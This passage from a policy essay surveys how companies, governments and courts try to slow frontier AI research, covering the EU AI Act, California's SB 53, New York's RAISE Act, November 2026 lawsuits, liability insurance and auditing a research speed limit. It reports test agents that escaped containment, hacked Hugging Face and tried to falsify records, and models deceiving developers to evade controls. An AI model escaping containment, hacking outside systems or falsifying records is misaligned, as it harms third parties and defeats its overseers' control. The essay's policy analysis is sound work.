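| Anthropic's 14-day wait | AI speeding up its own development unchecked | The previous model carries on with the research |
| Embedded evaluators | Hidden problems and mistrust between rivals | They can't order anyone to stop |
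| The employees' request for pacing tools | The race itself | It needs governments to act |

OpenAI's controls on experiments are the most complete of these. They respond directly to a known failure and protect people even if no other developer adopts them. The measures against racing are the least developed, as the race models would predict, because a company can't carry them out alone. None of the six reduces the prize for arriving first, which accounted for more of the danger in Gan's model than anything else.

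### Who gains from going slower

Companies that decide when their own research is too dangerous have a conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon raised this objection when he resigned from Anthropic, and Pachocki and Amodei largely concede it, since both want rules that a company can't set for itself. The dispute is over whether voluntary steps lead towards such rules or substitute for them.

Amodei believes Anthropic can spread good practices through what he calls a race to the top, in which it adopts a practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this recruiting tactic but objects to the wider strategy. He argues that Anthropic, in order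 to lead the race to the top, also races towards superintelligence and pushes its rivals to do the same. He considers even the standards Anthropic sets woefully inadequate.

OpenAI offered outsiders access to its models during training in the same month that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, which looks like the effect Amodei describes. But both companies were also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and from Washington, so it is hard to attribute OpenAI's offer to Anthropic's example. Companies also copied each other when they weakened their promises to pause.

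Another suspicion is that the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. 底线思维 argues that a slowdown would mean the companies behind never catch up, and that audits and compulsory standards would protect the leaders' market position by law. The argument has some merit. If a follower is six months behind and every developer halves its speed, the follower will need a year to reach the leader's present position, and the leader will still be just as far ahead in ability. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones.

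However, the measures the companies have adopted so far favor their competitors. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay gave everyone else time to catch up, and a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader but not its followers. These would be strange ways for market leaders to protect their position. Amodei's support for tighter controls on chip exports to China fits that motive much better, whatever other reasons he has for it.

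### When one developer refuses

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the employees' statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This has since proved slightly too strong. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed a new model for at least six weeks, both without waiting for other companies. Neither seems to have lost its leading position. This makes Geoffrey Irving's complaint that companies exaggerate how helpless they are more plausible.

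But a company can do this only while its lead lasts. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, two six-week delays would use up nearly all of that lead. Further delay would put a less cautious developer in front, and Anthropic's restraint would no longer determine how fast the most capable models arrive. Voluntary pacing can therefore gain some months at best if even one strong developer refuses to take part. A refusal also makes the others less willing to slow down, because their delays would help the developer they trust least.

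## What governments and courts have done

Unlike rival companies, a government can force a developer to slow down, but how much danger its rules prevent depends on the stage at which they start to apply. A rule can apply while a company is training and testing a model, when staff start using it at work, when it is released to the public, or only after someone is harmed. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before most AI law applies.

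| Measure | Earliest point at which it clearly applies | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Internal use | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Release to the public | Orders to correct or suspend a service |
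| UK testing agreements | Whenever a company agrees to a test | None |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Unlawful conduct at any stage, once someone sues | Court orders and penalties |

### Experiments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and guard against theft. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 55*, they must also reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use.

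A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the most demanding parts. Signatories must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also report how they use a model to develop other models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

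The code therefore looks like a rule about research practice, but Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research before release. The simplest way to reconcile these provisions is that a company's duties begin when it brings a model to market, and then cover how it developed that model. On this reading, a company that never released a model would have no duties for it, however dangerous its experiments were.

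The Hugging Face attack made this a practical dispute. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Euronews report in which the lawyer Barry Scannell said the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

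Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better, at least for the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents. It is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public shortly before the attack began, and an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market doesn't obviously cover tests done afterwards. Even if the Commission is right, it could only punish a careless test after it had gone wrong, not stop it in advance.

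Enforcement has barely started. The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one topic was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked them to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

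Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has few people to do this work, with about 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

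In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and left the research exemption in place.

### Internal use

Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is also uncertain. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it often does. The Act applies when a developer "puts into service" an AI system, which is defined to include supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. A company whose engineers in Dublin used an unreleased model to write code might therefore be covered. Pistillo would exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing done before internal use begins.

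The argument is plausible but has two weak points. First, a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) says the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Second, a company could keep its most capable models away from its European staff. Pistillo could reply to the second point that the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but a new model is hard to describe as the output of the model that helped build it.

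California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this uncertainty by mentioning internal use explicitly. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

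SB 53 lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, so a developer could satisfy much of the law by publishing a weak framework and following it carefully. The law may also miss accidents like July's attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident without injuries can count if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack counts. A law that required developers to report any unauthorised access to someone else's computers would plainly cover it.

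The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who noticed that nobody was watching a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

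The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators replace most of it with text modelled on California's law, and the new text dropped the ban. The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office to oversee developers. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law.

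Neither state requires companies to wait before using a new model internally or limits how fast they may improve their models. The federal government may also try to weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The federal government, Britain and China

In September 2026, Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and he has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). His reasons may be partly economic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a slowdown at a few companies could hurt the whole economy.

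The Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend a model in June, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Both actions followed a release or an accident. No federal law sets conditions for training a frontier model.

Congress has considered bills that would act earlier. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that deployed a model without taking part in the testing. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres. That would slow the growth of computing power, and with it the largest training runs, but laboratories could still run any experiment that fits on their existing chips. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, tighter resources can make a race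 with few competitors less safe. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes some federal regulation more likely, but Trump could veto a bill.

Britain has relied on agreements with companies. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on developers of the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. AISI's testers are perhaps the most experienced of any government's, but they can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, and they have no power to stop any dangers they find. eWeek reported this year that Anthropic had kept one of its Claude models out of AISI's pre-release testing.

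China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and expressly exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. The country's research ethics measures from the same year require outside experts to carry out a second review of some projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make safety-critical decisions. This requirement is one of the few national rules that apply to AI research before there is a product. It's hard to tell from outside how strictly institutions apply it to large language models, and the list of projects it covers doesn't mention loss of control or self-improvement.

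China officially supports international rules and safeguards against AI getting out of control, but it hasn't offered to limit the pace of its own research.

### International agreements

No international agreement limits the pace of AI research. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

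According to Uuk, Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, backed by the EU and 20 other countries. The US opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Without American support, a monitoring body could still usefully collect reports of accidents, but it couldn't require anyone to slow down.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. The ranking makes sense because a government gives up little by banning a use it doesn't want, whereas a speed limit restricts something it wants very much. The easier agreements would do the least to reduce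 the dangers of research itself.

### The November lawsuits

Because so few rules govern experiments, American plaintiffs have turned to much older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

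The complaint comes close to arguing in legal terms that research practice is a hazard. It blames OpenAI's culture for putting growth and rapid development above safety, and argues that outsiders shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising controls it didn't maintain. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 cases.

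OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every laboratory has the problem, that is a good reason to want a rule for the whole industry, though it would be a weak defence for OpenAI.

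Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, and a million such people would bring the total to $5 billion. A court order could matter more than the money, because it could require particular methods of containment and monitoring before OpenAI ran another test. The case is at its earliest stage, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

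Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
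- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No defendant had responded and no court had ruled when that account appeared on 13 November.

This case will be much harder to win than Bonta's. Hacking someone's computer is plainly illegal, but no statute forbids recursive self-improvement, so the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that attempting it is unfair or a public nuisance. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk but poor evidence of its size. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work, a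 kind of loss that California's supreme court accepted as sufficient in a 2023 case. Even then, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate.

A judge could slow AI research. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, but OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had added safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, though the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason for one.

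Bot Mutiny also mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so developers can be sued both for racing and for agreeing not to race. Congress could remove that conflict by exempting safety agreements from competition law. Altman has said companies needn't wait for such an exemption before working on safety. That is true of precautions each company takes alone, but less clearly true of a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

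### Making developers pay for the risk

Liability law can influence research without specifying how to do it. A laboratory that knows it must pay for any harm its experiments cause has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The laboratory also usually knows more about its experiments than a regulator does.

This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, a problem economists call judgment-proofness. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It saves society $10 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so it would save only $1 billion on average and wouldn't buy the precaution. A start-up worth $10 billion would save only $10 million. Liability would also fail if AI killed everyone, because nobody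 would be left to sue.

Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover it. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that this is most likely for catastrophes for which customers don't punish the company, such as a model escaping from a test. Trout wants a law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual insurer that they would own together. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own captive insurer, because the developer would still bear the risk.

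A mutual insurer could give rival developers a financial reason to make one another careful. Suppose five developers, each worth $1 trillion, had to share the cost of a disaster caused by any of them. The $3 billion precaution would then save the group $5 billion on average, so they would gain by insisting on it. American nuclear operators have a smaller arrangement of this kind. After a serious accident, every operator pays into a common fund, which together with private insurance provides about $16 billion.

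The nuclear example also shows the limit, because $16 billion is tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and the law caps what operators owe. A fund of $5 trillion is unrealistic, and much of it would be in AI shares, whose price would collapse after an AI disaster. Insurers would also have to set premiums without any past catastrophes to learn from. Trout's scheme looks most useful for accidents that cost billions. Those may be worth preventing partly because the same carelessness could lead to worse accidents.

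The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed covering the uninsurable part through punitive damages after smaller accidents. In the example above, the trillion-dollar developer could not pay $9 trillion of the harm. If one in every thousand near misses would become that disaster, a court could charge $9 billion for each near miss, so the developer would pay for the danger while it still could. But no court knows whether the right figure is one in a thousand or one in a million, which would reduce the charge to $9 million.

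European law is no better suited to accidents during research. New EU product liability rules cover software, but only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under them, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't. A model that escapes from a test also may not count as a product on the market. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions to the AI Act.

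### Checking a speed limit

None of these laws makes developers wait before using a new model to improve the next one, as Amodei's proposed speed limit on research would. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need to know when the company finished training the model and what staff used it for afterwards. Companies already log the jobs that run on their computers. A law could require them to record which model ran each job and store the records where staff couldn't change them.

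Inspectors could check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). This works only if the records are complete and the inspectors can recognise a violation. Completeness is the easier condition, because inspectors could compare the recorded jobs with the electricity and chip time that the data centres used. Recognising a violation is harder, because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to label a doubtful project as safety research.

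Rival countries are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their research records, so verification would have to rely more on hardware. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a run of 10^26 calculations keeps about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. An experiment one ten-thousandth of that size needs only about 290 chips for a day, and a laboratory could hide thousands of them among its ordinary work.

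Researchers also use small experiments to discover how to get more from each calculation. If software efficiency doubled every eight months, then after two years a training run at a fixed computing limit would produce a model as capable as one that originally needed eight times the computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

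A waiting period would also miss research that didn't use the new model. Staff could keep using the old one, think up better methods themselves, or train the next model on data they had already prepared. The rule would therefore do little to slow a field that moves too fast through many small improvements.
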